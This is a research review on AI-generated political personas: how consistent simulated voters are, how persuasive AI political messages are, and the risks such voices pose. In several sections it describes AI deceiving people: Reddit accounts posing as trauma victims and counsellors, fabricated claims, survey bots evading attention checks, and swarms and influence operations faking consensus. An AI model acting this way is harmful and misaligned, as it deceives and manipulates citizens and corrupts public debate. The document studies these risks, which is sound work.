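The method had mixed results with GPT-6.1-Sol. It did better than the alternatives when the researchers matched only the whole public's totals (an error of 2.47 against 3.91), but worse when they matched each party's totals (2.22 against 1.91). When a persona was described as more conservative on taxes, GPT made it more conservative on every tax question, whereas real people's views are less consistent even within one issue.

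The departures also had little effect on issues that the description left out. When it covered climate, banks and infrastructure but not veterans' care or taxes, correlations involving veterans' care or taxes remained 1.53 times the human level, about the same as with no departures. A designer therefore has to know in advance what the persona will be asked about, which is harder for a conversation than for a questionnaire.

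The simulated voters also reacted too strongly to what they read. In an experiment on news framing, real people's opinions moved by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Ordinary Qwen personas moved by 0.64, and the new ones by 0.39 to 0.48.

All three surveys were conducted in the United States, where two parties structure most political conflict. None of them included questions about people's reasons, so a persona based on the Democrat who is conservative on taxes would have no argument for that position. If someone asked for one, the model would have to invent it, and the invented argument might conflict with the persona's other views.

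### Tidier than voters, looser than legislators

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) asked 43 models to answer as a US voter, a member of the House of Representatives or a Supreme Court justice, without assigning them a party. It then compared their answers with those of real voters, legislators and justices.

The voter data came from 46 policy questions in a survey of 60,000 Americans. Each conservative answer counted as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and each respondent's score was the variance of these values. If s is the share of conservative answers, the variance is 4s(1 − s), which is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who splits evenly. The median voter scored 0.79, which corresponds to taking one side on about 73% of questions. The average was 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.60 for models, or about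 82%.

The paper's introduction places most models near the median voter, but by these numbers they are closer to strong partisans. The measure also treats any mixture of left-wing and right-wing views as inconsistent, so a free-market liberal who wants low taxes and open immigration would score as badly as someone answering at random.

Elites, by contrast, sided with one party more consistently than the models did. The median member of Congress scored 0.19 on a similar measure, which means siding with the majority of their own party on about 95% of votes. The median justice scored 0.30. The median model scored 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on court cases, so it sided with the two parties almost equally on the cases. The comparison is rough, because nobody had told the models which party they belonged to, and a bill's description often doesn't make clear which side supports it. Still, it suggests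 that a model without a detailed persona has more coherent views than a typical voter but follows a party line much less closely than a typical politician.

Post-training probably explains some of the models' consistency. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey to three models before and after post-training. Before it, the models were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. Afterward, they were about as consistent as strong partisans and had also moved to the left. Post-training may therefore make it easier for chatbots to imitate party spokespeople and harder for them to imitate ordinary voters.

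### Longer descriptions and life stories

Longer persona descriptions may not fix the stereotyping that short ones allow. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that adding detail made personas more alike inside the model. They described personas first by age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and background one at a time, measuring at each stage how far apart the personas were in the model's internal activity. In one large Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.38 to less than 6.

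The simulated answers also did not reliably reproduce which pairs of groups disagreed strongly in the human data. The correlation between human and simulated disagreement was weak or negative on all three of the study's tasks, which covered social and political opinions, moral dilemmas and the appeal of websites. It fell to −0.37 for GPT-4o on websites. The most negative results come from outside politics, but the findings give little reason to expect that adding attributes to a template will produce more varied simulated citizens.

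Life stories have worked better than lists of attributes. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) had models answer open-ended questions about a life, like those in an oral history interview. Each answer had to follow from the previous ones, and a second model rejected any that contradicted them. They generated about 40,000 of these interviews and matched them to real survey participants by age, party and other characteristics.

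They then had the personas rate both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. Real Democrats rated the Democratic Party 1.63 points more favourably than real Republicans did. With one Mistral model, personas based on a list of demographic facts reproduced almost none of this gap (0.05), while personas based on the interviews reproduced most of it (1.02). A different method using GPT-4o came closer, at 1.26, but its answers varied only about half as much as real people's.

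Checking the interviews for contradictions brought the personas' answers on another survey 41% closer to those of real Democrats and 54% closer to those of real Republicans. The check rejected factual contradictions, such as a person who grew up in California and later claimed to have always lived elsewhere, and stray text such as computer code. It didn't test whether opinions were consistent, so the improvement isn't evidence for consistent argument sets. A believable voter apparently needs a consistent biography, but someone with a consistent biography can still want both lower taxes and more welfare.

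It's unclear why more detail helped in one study and hurt in the other. Kang and colleagues used models that had not been through post-training, and their stories described one life instead of adding labels. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used mostly post-trained models. Given what Aldahoul and colleagues found, the choice of model may matter as much as the description, but neither study varied both. Bang and colleagues tried short life stories with post-trained models. With Qwen, the stories brought the correlations close to the human level, but reliability was less than half that of humans. With Gemma, they barely changed anything. Developers often don't release the versions of their models from before post-training, so these may not be available to everyone.

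### Changing their minds too easily

Converse described a second kind of constraint, in which a change in one opinion may require changes in others. Research on simulated belief change has mostly studied single opinions, but even for these, models differ from people.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* reran an experiment in which 341 people rated a statement about immigration or fuel, saw other people's ratings and could then revise their own. Twelve models played the same participants, using descriptions of their background and personality. People changed their ratings less than the models did. The correlation between how far someone was from the group and how far they moved towards it was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and significantly so for eight.

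Some of this apparent conformity could be noise. Someone who gives an unusually high first rating by chance will probably give a lower second one, which looks like moving towards the group even if they ignored the group's ratings. The researchers set the temperature high to make the answers more varied, so this effect may be larger for the models than for people. Repeating the experiment without showing the group's ratings would reveal how much of the movement was random.

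### The spokesperson and the voter

A party spokesperson's views should be highly constrained, because party members expect it and journalists look for contradictions. A persona playing a spokesperson should meet the same standard. We can test one such persona on its own by counting the contradictions in its commitment store and checking its positions against the party's programme.

Even elites may be consistent for reasons that have little to do with logic. Coppock and Green (2022) found that the opinions of elected officials and party activists are correlated at any given time, but that changing one opinion does not change the others. They suggest that people may be more likely to chide elites for taking inconsistent positions. Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022), in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, similarly point out that consistency may come from pressure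 instead of principled reasoning, in which case inconsistent voters are less of a worry for democracy. A spokesperson persona therefore mainly has to avoid being caught in a contradiction, which a consistent argument set is well suited to, and doesn't have to rethink its whole outlook whenever it concedes a point.

A persona of an ordinary voter can't be tested in the same way. Some real voters are ideologues and others agree with their party on almost nothing, so no single persona is too consistent or too inconsistent to be realistic. The test has to compare the whole simulated public with the real one. Opinions should be about as correlated in both, parties about as divided internally, and individuals about as likely to give the same answer when asked twice.

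Consistent and aligned argument sets would probably fail this test, mostly because of the alignment. Filtering on position scores puts every left-wing persona on the left on every issue, which removes the departures that Bang and colleagues had to add. Checking for conflicts is less of a problem, because it still allows unusual combinations such as low taxes and open recruitment. But it would exclude the many people in Converse's data who wanted more welfare and lower taxes.

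A designer who wanted to simulate voters could instead choose a side separately for each issue. Most choices would follow the persona's party, and all of them would stay fixed for that persona. The program would then retrieve arguments for each chosen side and leave in some of the conflicts, in roughly the proportions that surveys find. A persona might get no arguments on some issues, since many people hold opinions they can't give a reason for. Nobody appears to have built personas this way.

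Other uses fall between the two. An opponent for debate practice should be close to a spokesperson, while a bot that plays a typical supporter of the other party should be closer to a voter. Even for that bot, some extra coherence may be realistic. Converse describes an experiment in which students answered a questionnaire with logically related statements scattered among other questions. A week later their answers were less contradictory, although nobody had pointed out the connections. A voter who spends half an hour defending their views might also become more consistent.

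## Do people find synthetic political voices credible and persuasive?

Simulated voters have more consistent views than real ones, but the people who read or talk to them may not notice. In most experiments, people have found political text by language models believable, and often more persuasive than text by humans. It's much less clear whether giving the model a political persona makes any difference.

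### Imitating the Question Time panel

The most direct test of credibility uses the same 30 episodes of *Question Time* as the database by Robinson and colleagues. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took 520 answers from politicians, journalists and other panellists. For each one, they had ChatGPT (GPT-4 Turbo) write an answer of about 200 words in the speaker's name. The prompt contained the question, the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and an instruction to mimic the person in a conversational tone. It included no arguments or policy positions beyond any in that paragraph.

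A representative sample of 948 British adults then rated the answers on five-point scales. They knew the material came from *Question Time*, but not that a model had written some of it. One group saw single answers with the speaker's name, another saw the real answer and the imitation side by side, and a third saw single answers with the name and a short biography.

Herbold and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's d, which expresses a gap between two averages in units of the typical spread:

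d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the average ratings, and SD is the standard deviation of the ratings. If imitations averaged 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2, real answers averaged 0.5, and the standard deviation was 0.8, d would be (1.0 − 0.5)/0.8, or about 0.63. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen imitation would be rated higher than a randomly chosen real answer about 68% of the time when d is 0.66, and about 81% of the time when d is 1.25.

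In the next table, a positive number means that the imitations did better.

| What participants saw | Authenticity | Relevance | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, with the speaker's name | 0.66 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| Both answers, side by side | 0.22 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| One answer, with a biography | 0.28 | – | – |

The 0.66 figure probably overstates how well the model impersonated people. The first group rated the statement "The response to the question is authentic", which they could have taken to mean that the answer sounded sincere. The third group rated a more precise statement, that the answer came from the speaker described, and the gap was much smaller. The biography may also have contributed to this difference between the two groups.

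The side-by-side figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because each is presumably the average preference divided by the spread of preferences. If ratings of the two answers were unrelated, a d of 0.66 in the first row would correspond to 0.66/√2, or about 0.47, in the second. So the advantage in authenticity did shrink when people could compare the answers. The same conversion turns 1.23 and 1.25 into about 0.87 and 0.88, so the advantages in relevance and coherence held up.

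To check whether people would accept any transcript as real, Herbold and colleagues also showed participants real answers under the name and biography of a randomly chosen other speaker. Participants rated these as less authentic than real answers with the right speaker (d = 0.46) and less authentic than the imitations (d = 0.71), so they evidently had some sense of who would say what. But a d of 0.46 means that an answer with the right speaker would be rated above one with the wrong speaker only about 63% of the time, so an imitation doesn't have to be very accurate to pass. Participants were about equally confident in all three cases. Agreement between the two people who rated each item was modest, with a Cronbach's alpha (another measure of agreement) of at most 0.55.

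The participants who saw both versions judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answer and about a third to be similar. Similarity had no notable correlation with perceived authenticity (−0.16). People could therefore find a point the politician never made about as believable as an accurate paraphrase. However, two answers that differ in content can still support the same policy for different reasons. The study didn't test imitations that reversed a speaker's known position, which would probably be harder to pass off as real.

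### Live speech against composed text

The comparison was unfair to the panellists, who were speaking live on television with little time to prepare, while the model was writing to a set length with nobody interrupting. Transcribed speech also usually reads worse than prose.

The two kinds of answer also differed in style. Panellists used phrases such as "I think" much more often (d = 1.05), while the imitations had a more varied vocabulary (d = 1.67) and repeated more words from the question (d = 1.81). Imitations fairly often contained every significant word of the question, which may well have raised their relevance scores. A fairer test would compare the imitations with newspaper articles by the panellists, or have actors record both kinds of answer.

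"Coherence" in this study meant the logical flow of a single answer. Nobody judged whether a speaker's answer on health care was consistent with their answer on immigration, so the large effect is not evidence about ideological coherence.

After Herbold and colleagues revealed which answers came from the model, over 90% of participants kept their earlier opinions about AI in public debate. Of the 248 who left comments, 66 said the imitations were better than the real answers. More than 85% of all participants wanted any use of AI in debates to be disclosed.

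### How far a conversation moves opinion

An answer can sound authentic without changing anyone's mind. Crowdworkers judged which speaker in PERSUASIO's debates was more persuasive, but nobody measured whether the crowdworkers' own opinions had changed. Other experiments have measured opinion change by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation, or by comparing them with a control group.

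Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these studies. British adults held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models on 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two strategies that draw on the audience's values and experiences, did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

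People who already have firm views are harder to persuade. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for that candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than political advertising usually achieves. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the shift was at least 10 points. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In two later experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that seven newer models outperformed standard campaign advertisements and that Claude models were the most persuasive.

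Researchers disagree about whether a conversation with a model persuades people more than a written message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found shifts of about 2.5 to 4 points on immigration and school teaching, but no clear advantage for a six-turn conversation or a tailored message over a single generic one. Their experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points, and Hackenburg and colleagues found differences of about 3, so sample size doesn't obviously explain the disagreement. The two groups also used different models, topics and instructions.

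### Champions, canvassers and a throttled model

Comparisons with ordinary people are a weak test of AI persuasion, because most people have no practice at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore recruited stronger opponents for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, including the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

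The first column of figures shows how far each group moved opinion relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Because the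 limit changed length, speed and number of claims together, the result doesn't show which mattered most.

These results apply to text conversations between strangers, where the people being persuaded were paid to take part and weren't told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. A friend or a doorstep canvasser may do better than these persuaders did.

Much of the effect also fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third did. When the 2026 team contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points could matter in a close election. These effects came from very brief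 contact, and we don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase them.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI can also have sizeable effects on political behaviour. In the 2026 contest, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15p more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

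### The cost in accuracy

Models that make more claims also tend to make more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered the accurate share of its claims to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

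The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is only mildly reassuring, because people could hardly tell when claims were false. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

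Vargiu and Nai report that in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, models supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stay factual. A right-wing persona may therefore need more careful fact-checking. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) notes that arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission, so checking each claim isn't enough. Retrieving arguments from *Question Time* wouldn't ensure accuracy, because the database records what people said, whether or not it was true.

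### Does it help to play a partisan?

The large conversation experiments only required the model to argue for a side, not to play a political character. Aldahoul and colleagues found that explicitly telling a model to argue for a position made people about 10.6 percentage points more likely to end up on that side than letting it discuss the topic naturally.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a partisan persona in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. They had GPT-4 write short messages for and against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. For some messages, the model adopted the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican without naming the party, and for others it had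 no role. Eight political consultants wrote messages on the same claims, and 4,955 Americans each read three messages or, in the control group, none.

A positive number in the next table means the first kind of message was more persuasive, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison (points out of 100) | Arguing for the claims | Arguing against them |
|---|---|---|
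| Persona from the reader's party vs persona from the other party | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Persona from the reader's party vs no persona | +1.2 | −1.3 |
| Persona from the reader's party vs consultants | +4.2* | +1.1 |
| No persona vs consultants | +3.0* | +2.4* |

Overall, the persona had no detectable benefit. GPT-4 matched or beat the consultants with or without it. But all eight consultants were Democrats, and the role-playing model clearly beat them only on right-leaning messages, so right-wing consultants might have done better.

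This was also a weak test of personas, because many readers seem not to have noticed the role. *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models* reports that readers attributed 51% of the Democratic persona's messages to a Democrat, only 6 percentage points more than for messages written with no persona (45%). They attributed 42% of the Republican persona's messages to a Republican, compared with 35% of those written with no persona.

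The personas also lacked coherent politics. Each reader saw messages for all three claims or against all three. An author who argued for all three supported vaccine mandates, a position associated with the American left, but also called elections rigged and favoured deportations, which are associated with the right. The opposite set of positions was just as mixed. No reader saw three positions that an ordinary partisan would hold, so the experiment can't show whether a politically consistent author would have been more convincing.

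The overall result had some exceptions. A persona from the reader's own party was 4.3 points more persuasive than one from the other party when it argued that elections are rigged, and 3.7 points more persuasive when it argued against vaccine mandates. Among Democrats, the Democratic persona was also 3.7 points more persuasive than no persona on the election claim. A partisan voice may be most useful for persuading people of a position that their own side normally rejects. Covert propaganda uses this tactic, which is a reason to test it again with newer models and more recognisable personas.

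### When people know the speaker's party

A chatbot's openly stated party seems to affect people's feelings about the parties more readily than their opinions on issues. In Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 Americans talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and stance independently of each other, and found no evidence that any combination changed people's positions on the issue.

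People's feelings towards the parties did change, mostly when the supporter they talked to had an unexpected combination of party and opinion. People who talked to a supporter of the other party who agreed with them felt 4.3 points warmer towards that party than people who talked to a supporter of their own party who agreed with them. Talking to a supporter of their own party who disagreed with them made people feel 2.3 points cooler towards their own party. Nearly all the effects were gone a month later.

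Aligned argument sets would make such surprises rare. A designer who wants a persona to reduce hostility between parties might do better to include a few departures from the party line, as Bang and colleagues did for their simulated voters.

A partisan identity can also make people resist persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Among those who saw no warning, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. This group also wrote more and argued back more. The warning was about the chatbot's training and its maker's political connections, so the study didn't test a persona, but it suggests that a persona which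 openly supports the other party would lose some of the model's persuasive power.

### Nobody has tested coherence on its own

None of these studies isolates the effect of ideological coherence on persuasion. The PERSUASIO test comes closest to the method this report covers, but it couldn't separate the persona's effect from that of the rest of retrieval, which may simply have led the models to make more claims. Counting the claims in the debate transcripts would help show whether the number of claims explains why readers found the retrieval versions more persuasive.

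The 2026 experiments suggest that coherence may explain little of the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, they could no longer detect that difference. However, each conversation covered a single issue and the study didn't vary the AI's political character, so it didn't test what a coherent outlook would add.

Coherence would plausibly have only a small effect in a short conversation. People who barely notice false claims may also miss a conflict between the reasons someone gives on two issues. Coherence might matter more to someone who comes to trust a persona over weeks of conversation, or to an audience watching an opponent point out its contradictions.

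Designers may even have to choose between a more coherent persona and a more persuasive one. A persona that makes 37 claims has 666 pairs of claims that could conflict, but one that keeps to a few compatible arguments will probably make fewer claims and persuade fewer people.

An experiment could separate these effects by having each participant talk to one of three versions of a model, all taking the same positions. The first version would have a persona whose reasons fit together. The second would have the same persona with reasons that clash, like those of the imagined voter on health care and immigration. The third would have no persona. Researchers would need to match the versions' answers for length, number of claims and accuracy. Each participant would have to discuss at least two issues, because a clash between issues can't appear in a conversation about one.

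## What could synthetic political voices do to public debate, and what limits them?

Synthetic political voices could damage public debate in at least four ways. They could put false statements in a real person's name, pose as many citizens who all agree, answer opinion polls, or misrepresent the groups they claim to speak for. All four are technically possible and have some basis in real events, but there is much less evidence that any of them has moved public opinion.

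| Harm | Shown to be possible? | Seen in practice? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements in a real person's name | Yes | Yes, including in campaign advertising | Effect on votes unknown |
| Invented citizens who fake a consensus | Yes for single personas, not yet for large autonomous groups | Yes, mostly with people in charge | Usually little engagement |
| Contaminated opinion polls | Yes | AI probably answers some surveys, but there seems to be no confirmed case of a rigged election poll | A shift on one survey question about AI |
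| Caricature of the groups simulated | Yes | Yes, in simulated publics | Effect on the real groups unknown |

### False statements in a real person's name

British adults rated ChatGPT's imitations of *Question Time* panellists as more authentic than the panellists' own answers, so there is little doubt that language models can imitate political speakers convincingly. American campaigns have started to use such imitations. Fortune (October 2026) describes an advertisement in the 2026 midterm elections in which a Texas Senate candidate appears to deliver a fabricated monologue.

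The total reported in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (November 2026) is over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, mainly because the 2024 figure was so small (about $62,000 at most). About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Fortune reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI.

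These advertisements are not personas, because viewers all get the same message and can't argue back. Some of the ads used AI only in place of stock footage. The figures show that campaigns will use AI without saying so, but they don't measure how common political personas are.

Foreign operators have also borrowed real names. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), Russian operators working in Latin America used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. They also claimed to have used an email address that appeared to belong to a regional education authority.

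Building a persona from a politician's own recorded arguments could make an imitation more accurate. It could also make a single invented claim more believable, because the arguments around it would be the politician's own.

### Invented citizens

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether small language models that run on consumer hardware can maintain a political persona. Four models each played eight personas, from far left to far right, in 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In each discussion, every persona replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models never refused, and Olejnik posted none of the 11,520 replies online.

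Another model scored the replies, and no human rated them.

| Measure (range across the four models) | Replying to the post | Replying to a counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence to the persona's ideology (0.9 to 4.6) | 3.39–3.75 | 3.88–4.05 |
| Extreme replies, far-left and far-right personas only | 42–64% | 69–85% |

Olejnik concludes that counter-arguments strengthen a persona's ideology. But 30% of the adherence score depends on how forcefully a reply expresses its view, so a more heated reply scores higher even if its content is no closer to the ideology. The model that scored the replies was also a version of one of the four models tested. Each persona wrote only one reply per discussion, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that personas drift in long exchanges.

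Olejnik also suggests that unusual consistency could help expose automated accounts, since the personas kept similar stances and styles across topics. This fits the finding that simulated publics are more orderly than real ones. If so, a consistent argument set might make a fake citizen easier to catch. However, the study didn't measure how consistent real accounts are, and committed activists are also consistent.

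Even a good detector would flag many real people if fake accounts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fake accounts but also flags 5% of the real ones. It would flag 90 fake accounts and 495 real ones, so about 85% of the flagged accounts would be real.

### The ChangeMyView experiment

In the best-documented use of invented citizens on a live forum, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025. The forum lets posters award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

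The researchers reported success rates three to six times the human rate of about 3%. Comments tailored to the poster's apparent age, gender and politics succeeded 18% of the time, and untailored ones 17%. These rates can't cover all the comments, because 137 out of 1,783 is only 7.7%, less than three times the human rate. They presumably come from a smaller subset.

The comparison also gave the AI an advantage. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) explain in *How Far Did They Go?* that a program wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post and published the one a judge model preferred. Few human commenters work that way. A delta is only a public gesture on a forum for people who have asked to be persuaded, and it doesn't show that a change of mind lasted.

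Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators released. The account claimed an identity for itself in 43% of them. About 65% appealed to personal experience, and 4% cited formal credentials. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

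The released comments came from 33 accounts across 1,515 discussions, so an account rarely returned to the same discussion. Each comment only had to be believable for a couple of hundred words, and few readers would have compared it with what the account had said elsewhere. A coherent outlook across many issues probably adds little to this kind of deception, but it would matter more for an account that stayed in one community for months and got to know its members.

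The experiment broke the forum's rules, and the moderators say they would have refused permission. The models' instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal. Reddit considered legal action, and the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

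The harm to individual users may well have been small, but the harm to the forum is harder to dismiss. The moderators call the forum "a decidedly human space" in their announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). People have less reason to explain their views patiently to a stranger who may not be a real person.

### From single accounts to swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easier to detect.

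They are particularly concerned about fake consensus. People often take agreement among strangers as evidence, and this is reasonable if the strangers reached their views independently. If n people's judgements are equally reliable and their errors correlate at ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With no correlation, 1,000 people count as 1,000. At a correlation of 0.1 they count as about 10, and if one operator controls them all, they count as one. A swarm whose members have different ages, jobs and styles of argument hides this correlation, and personas built from different argument sets could do the same.

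Schroeder and colleagues mostly describe what swarms could do, and they present the harms as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) says many of the components are emerging, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. It distinguishes these swarms from coordinated synthetic personas, in which people still direct accounts with different identities.

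The influence operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 mostly look like the human-directed kind.

| Reported in 2026 | Origin | What the operators invented | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | China | Americans from various backgrounds, complaining that data centres raise electricity prices | Little authentic engagement |
| August | Russia | An "expert community" based in Israel | Relatively small audiences |
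| October | Russia | A research centre for Latin America, run through a fake "Mia Clark" | Category Five on a scale of how far operations spread |
| October | Iran | Journalists with false names | Almost 100 published articles |

The June case comes closest to the fake citizens a persona builder might worry about. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who planned to build trustworthy, everyday personas on Facebook that would interact with one another. Most of the posts OpenAI identified drew little or no engagement. The August operation was more elaborate, with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that its audience was also limited.

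Russia's October operation spread furthest in this group and was the first at its level that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Much of the centre's published work was original research by people in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, so the operation owed much of its credibility to real people. Its rating measures how far material spread, not whether anyone believed it.

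OpenAI's evidence is skewed towards operations that use its own models and that it catches. More careful operators may run other models on their own machines, and OpenAI says Chinese planning documents emphasise doing so.

### Contaminated opinion polls

Synthetic personas can also answer surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completed surveys in character. The program received a demographic profile and remembered its earlier answers, so that its age, income, family and opinions were consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions researchers use to catch careless respondents and simple bots. Westwood argues that researchers can no longer treat coherent answers as a sign of a real respondent, as they long had.

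When Westwood told the program to favour the Republicans, the share of its personas backing a Republican for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%, while their stated party affiliations barely changed. Westwood then calculated how many fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents, and the answer was 10 to 52.

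This calculation depends on how close the polls were. If one candidate leads by 30 respondents, adding 31 supporters of the other will reverse the lead, whether they are programs or paid humans. AI makes such respondents cheaper and harder to notice, but an attacker would still have to get them into the sample. Westwood says that panels anyone can join are most at risk, and that polls that sample from lists of addresses are probably immune.

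In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the threat is overstated. They distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when given a link, and agents that join a panel and stay on it undetected. Westwood demonstrated the second kind, but rigging polls regularly would require the third. Panels such as Prolific check identities and devices and track respondents over time. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction seems right.

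Estimates of how often AI already answers surveys vary widely. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to 211 people in person and to respondents on seven online platforms. Their five best tests flagged 2.4% of the in-person respondents. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific, not significantly different from the in-person share, to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

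We can correct these figures for false alarms. If the tests catch every AI agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, and f is the share flagged, then the share of agents is

(f − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024)

This gives about 4% for Prolific and 40% for MTurk. The true shares could be lower, because people who looked up or pasted in answers may also have failed the tests. They could also be higher if some agents passed.

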